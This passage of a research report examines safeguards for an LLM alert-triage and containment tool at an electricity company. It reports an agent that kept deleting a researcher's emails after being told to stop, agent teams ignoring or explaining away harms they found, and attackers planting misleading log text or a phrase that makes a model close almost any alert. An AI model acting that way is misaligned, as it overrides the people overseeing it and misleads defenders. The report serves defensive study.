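Other methods directly limit the share of given answers that are wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, calculate this share from how often the model is right overall, how often it answers, and how often its right answers pass the threshold for answering. On six sets of questions, an average of 25% of the answers given were wrong, which would be far too many for a tool that isolates machines. *CORA* (2026) similarly limits the rate of harmful actions among those carried out by agents that operate mobile phones.

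*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) continuously tracks the errors among released outputs for one organisation, even while its model changes. The guarantee is weakest at the start because it includes a margin that shrinks as more outputs are released. It also needs an automatic verifier to judge the outputs, which the company could build for firewall changes but not for closed alerts.

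No choice of method removes the need to abstain often if the model is often wrong. Kotte gives the minimum share of cases on which a tool must abstain:

(error rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

The company's tool is wrong in 68% of its containment proposals. To reduce the error rate among executed actions to 5%, it would have to abstain on at least 66% of proposals, even with a score that ranked every right proposal above every wrong one.

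### Missed attacks and the shortage of wrong cases

When the tool proposes closing an alert, the company needs to limit the chance that it goes ahead if the alert is a real attack. Only one of the tool's 1,941 closures a day is wrong, so a guarantee that at most 1% of closures are wrong would already be met and would catch no more attacks.

If a suitable score let through 5% of wrong closures and 70% of right ones, the tool would miss one attack every 20 days instead of one a day. The analysts would also receive about 582 alerts a day that the tool was right to close, which at half an hour each would take another 36 people. *READY or Not* (2026) notes that an abstention rate alone cannot show whether a deployment is acceptable, because the result depends on what happens to the referred cases. If the analysts only skim them, the company may gain little.

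The company would also struggle to find enough wrong closures for calibration. With *n* cases, the lowest limit that the method can guarantee is:

1 ÷ (*n* + 1)

A 5% limit needs at least 19 wrong closures, and a 0.1% limit needs at least 999. With fewer, the third step of the calculation points past the end of the list, and the tool has to abstain every time. A year of random checks would uncover about 19 missed attacks, just enough for the 5% limit, but finding 999 at that rate would take 53 years. Simulated attacks would be quicker to collect, but the guarantee would then cover only attacks like them.

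Rare but dangerous cases make the shortage worse because they need their own thresholds. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied the commands that agents send to other software. Fields naming a command's target, such as the recipient of a payment, made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit on errors across all fields could therefore allow errors in about 8% of the target fields, if all the errors fell there.

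They recommend a separate limit for each type of field, but they had at most 22 calibration cases for passwords and other credentials. The lowest limit they could guarantee for these credentials averaged from 6.7% to 63.6%, depending on the model.

If one attack in 200 involves plant equipment, the company's tool could miss all of those and still meet a 1% limit on missed attacks overall.

### When the model is consistently wrong

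Consistency is useful only if wrong answers vary more than right ones, and sometimes they don't. In the triage study, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite repeated all its verdicts in a second run, including the wrong ones. If the log doesn't mention that a maintenance visit was cancelled, the model will lack that fact on every attempt.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these *self-consistent errors*. It found that they stay as common or become more common as models get larger, while inconsistent errors become rarer. All four types of error detector it tested had trouble with them. The paper proposes adding internal signals from a second LLM, because different models often make different consistent errors. However, a second model cannot supply a fact that is missing from the log.

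Step-by-step reasoning can make agreement among a model's answers even less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model on five sets of questions, with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the larger model on a set of hard science questions, the chance of a match rose from 61% to 74%.

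Reasoning also reduced the models' errors, and the two effects roughly cancelled out when the models voted on an answer. Still, agreement among the remaining errors is weaker evidence than it looks, and the incident-response experiment used a reasoning model.

The conformal guarantee can still hold when a tool makes consistent errors. If these errors appear often enough among the calibration cases, they raise the threshold. When more than 5% of the calibration cases have a perfect score of 1, a 5% limit sets the threshold at 1. The guarantee then holds, but the tool is useless because it never acts. If consistent errors are rarer in calibration than in service, the tool keeps acting and takes more wrong actions than the guarantee allows.

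#### Testing every action in a digital twin

A digital twin can catch an error that the model makes consistently, because it runs the action instead of relying on the model's assessment. But in the design by Hammar and colleagues, only proposals with low consistency go to the twin, so it doesn't test consistent errors.

Two later systems run the commands for every chosen action in the digital twin. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) tests one of them on five servers and three attack scenarios. Its recovery actions took 15.1% less time on average than those of leading general-purpose LLMs.

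*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) used a network of 33 components and also checked the diagnosis. The model infers what the attacker did, and the digital twin replays that attack. If the effects differ from the evidence in the real network, the model revises its account before planning the recovery. The system recovered from attacks 18 to 31 percentage points more often than leading LLMs.

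These are small test networks, and a twin is useful only to the extent that it matches the real system. The company could probably copy its office servers fairly well. A substation would be harder to copy because the twin would also have to reproduce how relays and breakers respond to changing current. A twin also can't show whether a login at three in the morning came from an engineer or an intruder with the engineer's password, since both could leave the same records.

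### Attackers and changing conditions

The conformal guarantee assumes that future wrong proposals resemble the ones used for calibration, and an attacker has an incentive to make them different. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) found that a guarantee calibrated to hold 90% of the time on clean inputs held only 74% of the time when misleading text accompanied the question.

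In security, the attacker can write that text. A convincing excuse in a log can sway all three proposals in the same way, so they agree more even as the model goes wrong. The triage study used a simple form of abstention, a rule limiting which alerts a model could close. The rule made such excuses work less often but did not stop them.

Ordinary changes can break the guarantee too. When Kotte moved thresholds to new datasets on which the models' error rates were already above the target, 14 of 16 transfers exceeded the target. All eight of Li's transfers between security datasets stayed within the 5% limit, but in one of them the tool labelled only 4.3% of alerts correctly because it abstained on nearly all the rest.

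A tool can adjust its threshold as it receives feedback on which of its decisions were wrong. In Kotte's tests, this reduced violations from 60% to 4% when conditions changed gradually, but it didn't fix the 14 failed transfers. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) extends the approach to feedback that is incomplete or chosen by an adversary, with a guarantee that tightens as cases accumulate. All these methods need feedback on whether the tool was right. If the company's tool closes an alert about a real attack, that feedback may arrive weeks later, when somebody discovers the intruder, or never.

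## Can permissions, fallbacks and human approval contain a wrong output?

Some wrong outputs will get through even with checkers and abstention. The electricity company can limit the harm in advance by restricting what its tool can reach and do, and by letting a person or a simple program stop it. These measures work even if nobody knows how often the model is wrong, but they protect much better against needless isolation than against missed attacks.

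### What the tool can reach

*Least privilege* means giving each user or program only the access that its job requires. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an LLM assistant for a university's security centre on this principle. The assistant could call only a fixed set of functions that read data without changing anything, so if it misunderstood an alert, it might cause a wasted investigation but could not disconnect a machine.

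The software that carries out actions has to enforce the restriction, because a model may ignore a written instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. At the electricity company, the system that isolates machines should therefore refuse any request from the tool's account that concerns a machine outside the office network.

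The company can let data travel only from the plant to the business network, as CISA and its partners suggest. Some operators do this with a *data diode*, which has a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the business side, so no command can travel back through it, whatever the model outputs.

A one-way link also stops the tool from requesting more evidence from the plant, which could make it somewhat less accurate. In the triage study, Gemini 4 missed fewer attacks when it could investigate. The link also leaves other routes into the plant open. The company's engineers still log in through a gateway, and an intruder might do the same. An analyst who believes a false report can phone the control room and ask somebody to disconnect a server by hand.

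### What the tool may do

Some agent systems use an approval gate to sort actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version that sorts them by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if wrong. "Deny" rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally, "allow" rules then let low-risk actions through, and everything else goes to a person.

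An LLM may not classify actions reliably. Yan used one to label software functions by their consequences, such as deleting something or spending money, and simulated a rule against each kind of consequence. The system let through 14% of the functions that the rules should have blocked. The electricity company's tool has only a few possible actions, so engineers can classify them by hand.

Rate limits cap the damage from repeated mistakes. Suppose the tool may isolate up to five office laptops a day without approval, each for one hour unless an analyst extends it. About a third of its containment proposals concern real attacks, so on an average day it would isolate one or two laptops correctly and three or four needlessly. Even if all five were mistakes, employees would lose only five hours of work in total.

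An attacker could exploit this limit by using suspicious logins to trigger five isolations and then starting the real attack. Once the tool has reached the limit, the system should therefore send further proposals to an analyst instead of discarding them. The company also has to test that it can reverse an isolation. If isolation cuts a laptop off from the system that sends the reconnection command, a technician will have to reconnect it in person.

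The company could assign authority for three typical actions as follows:

| | Adding a note to a ticket | Isolating an office laptop | Isolating a control server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company undo it? | Yes, at once | Yes, but the employee loses working time | It can restore the connection, but not any damage in the meantime |
| Harm if it is wrong | The note may mislead an analyst | One person cannot work | Operators may lose sight of the grid |
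| Level of authority | Acts alone | Acts alone within the limits, and after approval beyond them | Only advises |
| Technical limit | Can add notes but not edit or delete others | Registered office laptops only, five a day, one hour each | The tool's account has no permission and no path into the plant |

Even a note that an LLM adds to a ticket can do harm. It may repeat false explanations that an attacker planted in a log, and an analyst or another LLM may later read them as the company's own findings. The ticket system should mark the note as AI-written and link each claim to its source.

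When the tool flags the control server as suspicious, a grid engineer and a security analyst decide what to do. They may be able to do something narrower than isolating the server, such as blocking the gateway's connections into the plant, which leaves the operators' screens working.

### Handing control to a fallback

*Runtime assurance* means watching a system as it runs and taking control away from an untrusted component before it causes harm. One established design for this is the Simplex architecture. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, engineers have applied the pattern to flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

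- A high-performance controller normally runs the system, with no guarantee of safety.
- A simple, safe controller can take over in situations that might become dangerous.
- A monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

In an aircraft, the monitor might compare speed and altitude with fixed limits. At the electricity company, it could count isolations per hour or measure how long the tool takes to answer. These figures wouldn't reveal a rise in missed attacks, so the company would have to create another measure for the monitor to track.

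The monitor could hide 20 simulated attacks among each day's alerts and switch to the fallback if the tool missed four or more. A tool that missed 5% of them would trigger the switch by chance about once every two months. If its miss rate rose to 31%, Gemini 4's rate in the triage study, it would have a 91% chance of triggering the switch on the first day. However, the monitor would only detect failures to catch attacks like the simulated ones.

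A separate monitor could also make it easier to replace the model. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that the safety argument should rest on the gate that admits or rejects actions, so that developers can change the model without redoing the argument. It warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks this separation. The company could easily break it too if its monitor allowed any isolation for which the model stated 90% confidence, because the safety argument would then depend on how that model reports confidence.

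The design doesn't carry over perfectly from aircraft. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out that such monitors usually guard controllers that act continuously, whereas a change to a computer network is a single step. A monitor can correct an aircraft's course a moment later, but it has to judge whether to isolate part of a network before the isolation happens. Its judgement of whether the isolation makes sense in context is still probabilistic. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes it as an open question how to adapt these methods to LLM agents, whose failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware.

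The fallback also has to be able to do the work. CISA and its partners advise operators to plan how they would bypass or replace the AI, and warn that staff may lose the skills to manage without it. The electricity company could have too few people as well. If the tool failed, the four analysts who handle its escalated alerts could investigate only 64 of the day's 2,000 alerts. A random 64 would include, on average, fewer than one of the 20 attacks. The company therefore needs conventional rules that put the most serious alerts first, and probably a contract for extra analysts in an emergency.

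### How well do analysts catch the AI's mistakes?

Suppose the company requires approval for every isolation. About 40 of the tool's 59 daily proposals target legitimate activity. A reviewer who catches 90% of these lets 4 needless isolations through each day, and one who catches 50% lets 20 through.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured something close to this catch rate. In this Microsoft experiment, 167 professional analysts each judged whether 25 reported emails were malicious. Fifty-two worked without AI, 56 saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's agent, and 59 received the emails in an order based on the agent's verdicts but did not know that AI was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono altered its verdicts to add one false alarm and one missed attack to each queue.

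| Email | Analysts who got it wrong with AI verdicts | Analysts who got it wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, but the agent called it safe | 46% | 17% |
| Safe, but the agent called it malicious | 54% | 48% |

The difference in the first row is strong evidence of over-reliance. The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance, and Bono concludes that analysts do not simply approve the agent's warnings. But the analysts were poor at rejecting false alarms even without AI. If the electricity company's reviewers accepted 54% of needless proposals, about 22 isolations a day would go ahead by mistake.

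They might do better than that, because analysts in the experiment spent about a minute on each email, compared with half an hour per alert at the company. The analysts in the experiment also earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a safe one, which gave them a reason to call doubtful emails malicious.

With the agent, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if it made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many under less favourable assumptions. Most of this gain came from letting the agent close emails it classified as safe without anyone reading them.

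Analysts who check those closed emails can catch some of the agent's misses, although Bono argues that such checks would achieve little because analysts tend to agree with the agent. In the experiment, analysts who saw the wrong verdict caught 54% of the planted misses, and those without AI caught 83%. If the electricity company randomly checked closed alerts, a year of checks would include about 19 missed attacks. At the experiment's rates, analysts would recognise about 10 of them if they saw the tool's verdict and 16 if they didn't, so the company should hide the verdict from them.

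Two other randomised trials found benefits but do not show how people performed when the AI was wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, gave 148 participants two alerts to investigate. Those using Dropzone AI's product were 45% and 61% faster on the two alerts, and 22% and 29% more accurate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes a 2023 Microsoft trial in which an LLM assistant made 149 novices about 26% faster and 7% more accurate. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and Dropzone AI took part in the other study, so independent trials would be more convincing.

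Analysts seem more critical in everyday work. In the last months of a 14-month field study, Banstola and colleagues compared their assistant's drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets from six experienced analysts. The analysts reused at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of cases, but kept its verdict in only 67%. They kept its recommended action in 69% and removed it in the other 34 tickets. For example, they knew that students often set up a kind of network connection that the assistant flagged as suspicious.

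Nobody independently checked whether the analysts' decisions were right. The analysts never added an action that the assistant had not recommended, so their review mainly reduced needless actions. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, based on how long they thought manual work took.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from the security centres of 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. As these practitioners delegated more to LLMs, their concern shifted from false alarms to attacks missed because people trusted the model too much.

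### Making approval more reliable

People approve more carelessly when they see too many requests or cannot tell what a request would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain the effect of the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of growing trust, and suggests showing whether an action can be undone. The electricity company's prompt should therefore say "operators will lose this control screen", not just name the server.

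Standing rules can reduce the number of approval requests, but only if they allow or forbid actions outright. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant, which went beyond their instructions in 7 of its 18 actions. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of these excessive actions. Another group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of excessive actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in this group than in the group that reviewed every action. Security analysts may be more careful, but an "ask" rule still leaves them to decide each time.

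Another remedy is to have analysts record their own verdict before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. According to *ContextBuddy* (2025), recording a verdict first may also lead experienced analysts to distrust good advice. Its approach is to present evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one.

Explanations help most when checking them is easier than doing the whole task. Banstola and colleagues' assistant at first reported its findings only in text, and analysts used it on three tickets in four weeks. After it began attaching screenshots of the original sources, they used it on 105 tickets in the next nine weeks. This shows that analysts found its reports more useful, but not that they made more accurate decisions.

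### The cost of waiting

The main argument against human approval is that attackers may finish before anyone approves a response. *Breakout time* is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports figures from the security company CrowdStrike. The average breakout time fell from 1 hour and 58 minutes in CrowdStrike's 2018 report to 29 minutes for criminal attacks in its 2026 report, where the fastest took 27 seconds.

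An analyst who takes half an hour per alert will often finish after the intruder has moved on, even if they start immediately. AI may make intruders faster still. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a human attacker. But Rapid7, another security company, reports that people still direct most of the attacks it tracks.

The company can avoid much of the delay by authorising reversible actions in advance. The tool can then isolate an office laptop within seconds, and an analyst decides afterwards whether to reconnect it. This doesn't work for a control server, because isolating one needlessly can do harm within seconds. For control servers, the company can save time by keeping a grid engineer on call and rehearsing the narrower responses.

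Approval is often not the slowest step in responding to an attack. In September 2026, attackers used AI agents against the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers. By Columbus's account, the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes but took 19 hours to begin responding and another nine to contain it. During those 19 hours, the team was developing a containment plan and its volunteers had to assemble in person. A company that had already agreed on a plan would probably have responded much sooner.

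### Why teams of agents check less

To avoid waiting for a person, a vendor might use several AI agents that check each other's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that such teams can behave less safely than a single agent running the same model. In one experiment, a single agent or a team of nine built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but doing both was impossible.

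Teams of agents gave more weight to cost than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by a team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for two less capable ones. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A good result on one task therefore doesn't show that a team will be safe on another.

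Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent looks after its own part and none looks after the whole. Teams tested the finished software less often and found fewer of its harmful results. When they found harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding and fixing harm statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

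Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it.

The experiments used only Claude models and did not involve cyber defence, but a security team of agents could fail in the same way. One agent might collect the logs, another judge the alert and a third draft the instruction to isolate the machine, without any of them checking whether that machine runs the control room. The company could make one agent responsible for that check, but that agent is also an LLM, so the company should still enforce the rule in ordinary code.

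### The attack that nobody was told about

When the tool wrongly closes an alert, it doesn't change any machine, exceed any limit on isolating machines or send a request to a reviewer. The company can catch more of these errors only if it also restricts which alerts the tool may close.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested this approach in alert triage. In its complete system, a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts without consulting the LLM. Across three simulated networks, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. The model closed none of the remaining 25 attacks, but with so few cases its true miss rate could still be as high as 11%. On three new networks, it closed four attacks.

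The electricity company could do the same with all alerts from plant equipment. If this added 100 alerts a day to the analysts' queue, they would need another 50 hours a day, more than they now spend on all the alerts the tool escalates.

Even then, some attacks raise no alert. The study's complete system kept 61% of the attacks in the first three networks, but it detected only 17% of attacks of types the researcher had not used to tune it. Without an alert, a reviewer has no verdict to reject, and a monitor watching the LLM won't notice anything wrong. The company then has to rely on protections that work without anyone detecting the intruder, such as the barriers between the office and the plant and the separate equipment that shuts a turbine down.

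## How is the case for deployment argued, and what happens when the model changes?

The electricity company may have good test results, checkers, permissions and a fallback, but it still has to show why these together make the tool acceptable. Safety engineers do this with an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting.

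The argument breaks a top claim into sub-claims. If all the sub-claims are true, the top claim should follow. Evidence, such as a test result or a network diagram, supports each sub-claim. A *defeater* is a reason why the argument might fail even though the evidence looks sound, for example because a test used the wrong kind of log. A good case lists the defeaters its writers can think of, with either an answer to each one or a statement that it is still open.

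Real cases can be enormous. One for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

### A short case for the electricity company

Suppose the company's top claim is that the tool will not cause the company to lose control of the grid, meaning that operators can always see the grid's state and open or close its breakers. The tool could contribute to a loss of control in four ways, so the case needs four sub-claims.

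| Sub-claim | Evidence | What it depends on | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool cannot disconnect a machine at level 2 or below | Its account has no permission there, and testers' attempts failed | The system around the model | The inventory lists a control-room server as an office computer |
| Nobody can enter the plant through the tool | Data leave the plant over a one-way link | The system around the model | A technician adds another connection for remote support |
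| Bad advice from the tool will not lead staff to disconnect plant equipment | A grid engineer must agree, and engineers rejected planted bad advice in drills | Mostly people, partly the model | Engineers come to trust the tool and stop checking |
| An intruder whose alert the tool closes will not reach the controllers | The tool misses about 5% of attacks, and the network barriers stopped simulated intruders | The barriers and the model | The intruder logs in through the gateway with an engineer's password |

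The first two sub-claims hold whatever the model outputs, so an assessor can check them by ordinary methods. The last one combines the rate at which the model misses attacks with the rate at which intruders get past the network's barriers. The tool misses one attack a day, or 365 a year. If the barriers stop all but one in 1,000 of the intruders behind those attacks, the company should expect one to reach the controllers about every three years. A new model that missed 10% of attacks would shorten that interval to about 16 months.

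Analysts would do even worse without the tool. They would miss about ten attacks a day, and an intruder would get through the same barriers about every 100 days. These figures are based on the assumption that the barriers work equally well against every intruder. That is probably too optimistic, because someone skilled enough to deceive the tool may also be better at getting past a firewall.

Doubts about the sub-claims add up. If the company is 95% sure of each of the four, it can be only about 80% sure of the top claim.

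The wording of the top claim matters too. The company might argue that when the tool misses an attack, the intruder "causes" the harm and the tool doesn't. The last sub-claim would then be unnecessary, and the tool that closes all 2,000 alerts unread would pass easily. The company therefore needs a second top claim, that it misses no more attacks with the tool than without it. Nearly all the evidence for that claim has to come from the model's performance.

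### AMLAS and certificates for LLM applications

The best-known method for arguing the model's part of a case is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, each with a template argument for the developer to complete:

1. **Scoping.** The developer works out which of the whole system's safety requirements fall on the model. At the electricity company, the main one is the limit on missed attacks.
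2. **Requirements.** The developer turns these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, such as "misses at most 5% of attacks in every log format, including attacks with a cover story in the log".
3. **Data.** The developer shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keeps separate sets for training, for its own tests and for the final verification.
4. **Learning.** The developer justifies its choice of model and its training method.
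5. **Verification.** Testers try the finished model on data that its developers did not use.
6. **Deployment.** The developer shows that the model still meets its requirements inside the real system, and sets up monitoring for inputs that the earlier stages did not allow for.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that a developer trains on labelled examples, such as one that spots pedestrians for a self-driving car. The electricity company's vendor builds on another firm's general-purpose LLM, so it can offer little evidence about the training data or the learning process. The argument then has to rely much more on verification, although testing alone cannot show that serious misses are extremely rare.

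In *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues propose a way to certify the whole application. They distinguish between standalone models such as chatbots, LLMs that produce something for other software to use, and LLMs that choose between actions. A patching tool produces code and the company's triage tool makes decisions, so the two need different evidence.

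Conventional certification defines a property and a test for it in advance, and the application passes or fails. Bena and colleagues point out that this assumes the software is deterministic. Their scheme instead maps the behaviour that supports a property and uses the map to decide what evidence to collect, from the model's first training to its final output.

They also describe obstacles that no scheme can easily remove. Developers of closed models reveal little about how they trained them, and even published training data are too large to inspect. Some properties, including robustness, have no agreed definition for LLMs. The scheme is still a research proposal, though the team has tried it on an application that assesses the security of cloud systems. Vendors can already obtain certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, but these do not show that a tool's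 verdicts are right.

### Arguing for what one already believes

People who set out to argue that their system is safe tend to notice the evidence in favour and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wanted engineers to look instead for ways a system could be dangerous.

The British military learned this from the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case finished the year before had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft must be safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

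The electricity company could make the same mistake after a quiet year with its tool. A year in which the tool missed many attacks could also look quiet, until an intruder did something visible.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people who knew the aircraft write them in-house, and rename them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Listing defeaters serves the same purpose, but authors may list only those they can answer. The company would do better to have somebody outside the project look for defeaters, and to judge that person by how many serious ones they find.

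### Letting an LLM write the case

A large assurance case can take months to write, so researchers have proposed using LLMs to do some of the work. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman looked for evidence that this works. They found 14 publications on the idea, most of them about using LLMs to write parts of an argument or to suggest defeaters. Only eight described a test of how well the method worked.

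Some of these tests covered the notation for assurance cases. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing them doesn't show that a model can judge whether an aircraft is safe. Other tests compared the model's output with human work. In one, an LLM looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had found. But the examples in such tests were far simpler than real cases, and they were older than the models, which may have learned them in training.

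Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody has yet shown these tools to be effective. As an example of an LLM misreading a question, they describe a Google search about safety cases for "PES", presumably programmable electronic systems. The AI summary interpreted PES as personal protective equipment and discussed masks and gloves.

Models have improved greatly since then, and a current one would be less likely to make that mistake. The other main objection, which applies even to better models, is that supervising an LLM's argument is a different task from writing one, and researchers don't know how well people do it. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025) distinguishes assurance cases that are good despite their writers' struggles from those that are good because of them. An engineer who has to work out why an intruder cannot get from the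 gateway to a relay may discover that one can, but the same engineer may simply agree with a fluent paragraph that says it is impossible.

Using an LLM to suggest defeaters is less risky, because a person can quickly discard a useless suggestion. But Graydon and Lehman note that a checklist of common defeaters might help people as much, so a fair test would compare the two.

### When the vendor changes the model

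An assurance case describes the system as it was when the case was written. The company's tool sends alerts to a model on external servers, and the vendor can replace that model overnight. The verdicts may then change even though the program that forwards alerts from the company's network stays the same.

*AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes two kinds of change that may bypass utilities' mature approval procedures. A vendor may add a feature to software that passed the utility's checks two years earlier, or staff may give an existing tool access to more data.

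In North America, the binding rule on such changes is CIP-010, a security standard written by NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability. It covers the computers that matter most to the grid and the systems that monitor them, including those for log monitoring and alerting. If the company's tool decides which control-centre alerts reach an analyst, the rule probably applies to it.

The version in force, CIP-010-4, relies on a *configuration baseline*, which Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* explains is a record of the operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. The utility must authorise and document any change from the baseline, and check that the change has not weakened its security controls.

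A model on a vendor's server is not on that list. If the vendor replaces it, the company's operating system, software, ports and patches stay the same, so the company has nothing to authorise or test. If the company ran the model on its own server, a new version would more clearly count as a change to installed software.

Another standard, CIP-015-1, does use a baseline of behaviour, but the baseline covers the network's behaviour, not the model's. Two models that gave opposite verdicts on an alert could produce almost identical traffic.

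#### The next version of the standard

NERC has rewritten CIP-010 to suit virtual machines, which operators can create, copy and delete within minutes. FERC, the federal energy regulator, approved the new version, CIP-010-5, in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The table compares the old rules with the final draft of the new ones, NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024).

| | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5 |
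|---|---|---|
| Changes that the utility must authorise | Those that depart from the recorded baseline | Those that alter the behaviour of a technical security control, as the utility defines it |
| A vendor replaces a hosted model | Not covered if the baseline stays the same | Covered if the utility treats the tool's verdicts as part of a control |
| Regular monitoring of the most critical systems | Changes to the baseline, every 35 days | Unauthorised changes to seven kinds of setting, every 35 days |

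The new wording suits LLMs much better, because a model that closes different alerts has changed how the company's alerting behaves. But the company decides which changes count, and it could leave the model out. It could also authorise automatic changes in advance, so a blanket approval of the vendor's updates might be enough. Checking the seven monitored settings, which include installed software, logging and user accounts, would not reveal a new model on the vendor's server.

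The monitoring duty also applies only "per system capability", so a utility can use another safeguard if its system cannot do what the rule requires. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings, and a utility might argue that a hosted LLM is similar. FERC objected that utilities could grant themselves this exception without telling anyone, and ordered NERC to develop criteria for the exception and require utilities to report when they use it.

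FERC's order took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026), and the new standard becomes mandatory in 2028. Until then, utilities that want control over model changes mostly have to arrange it themselves.

### What the remedies cost

The company can combine several remedies. Measurements of their costs are hard to find, but the kinds of cost are fairly clear.

| Remedy | What the company gains | Main costs |
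|---|---|---|
| *Pinned version*: the vendor keeps the same model in place until the company agrees to a change | Verdicts from the model it tested | Security fixes and better models arrive late, and the vendor will eventually retire the old model |
| *Regression tests*: the company runs the same alerts through the old and new models | A direct comparison before it switches | Analysts need 500 hours to establish the right verdicts on 1,000 alerts, and must keep adding new attacks |
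| *Signed model record*: the vendor certifies which model it is running | Proof of which model gave a verdict | The vendor has to cooperate and may need special hardware |
| *Drift monitoring*: the company submits the same alerts every day and compares the verdicts | A warning of changes that nobody announced | The warning comes after the change, and some warnings are false |
| *Contractual notice*: the vendor announces changes in advance | Time to test | The vendor may charge more, and urgent fixes cannot wait |

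Besides the model's weights, the contract should pin the vendor's instructions to the model, its filters and the functions that the model can call, because these also affect the verdicts.

Pinning conflicts with a common view in security that newer software is safer. *LLM Scalability Risk for Agentic-AI and Model Supply Chain Security* (Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh, 2026) proposes an index of how ready an LLM is for large-scale security work. One of its six factors is how often the model is updated, with a target of twice a day. That target may suit an app store that faces new malware every hour, but the electricity company could never finish testing one version before the next replaced it.

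The hardest case is an urgent fix. Suppose researchers publish a phrase that makes the pinned model close almost any alert. The vendor has a newer model that resists the phrase, but the company needs three weeks to test it. Intruders can use the phrase during those weeks, but if the company switches at once, its evidence about missed attacks no longer applies.

For those three weeks, the company could run both models and close an alert only when both agree that it is harmless. An intruder would then have to deceive both models. If each model wrongly escalated 2% of the alerts caused by legitimate activity, and never the same ones, false alarms would rise from about 40 a day to 79, adding about 20 hours of work a day for the analysts.

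Regression tests can also mislead the company if it looks only at the total score. Suppose the old and new models each miss 20 of 400 test attacks. If the two sets have no attacks in common, intruders can now get through with 20 methods that the tool used to catch. Any extra rules the company wrote to cover the old model's weaknesses will not help against those methods.

#### Proving which model is running

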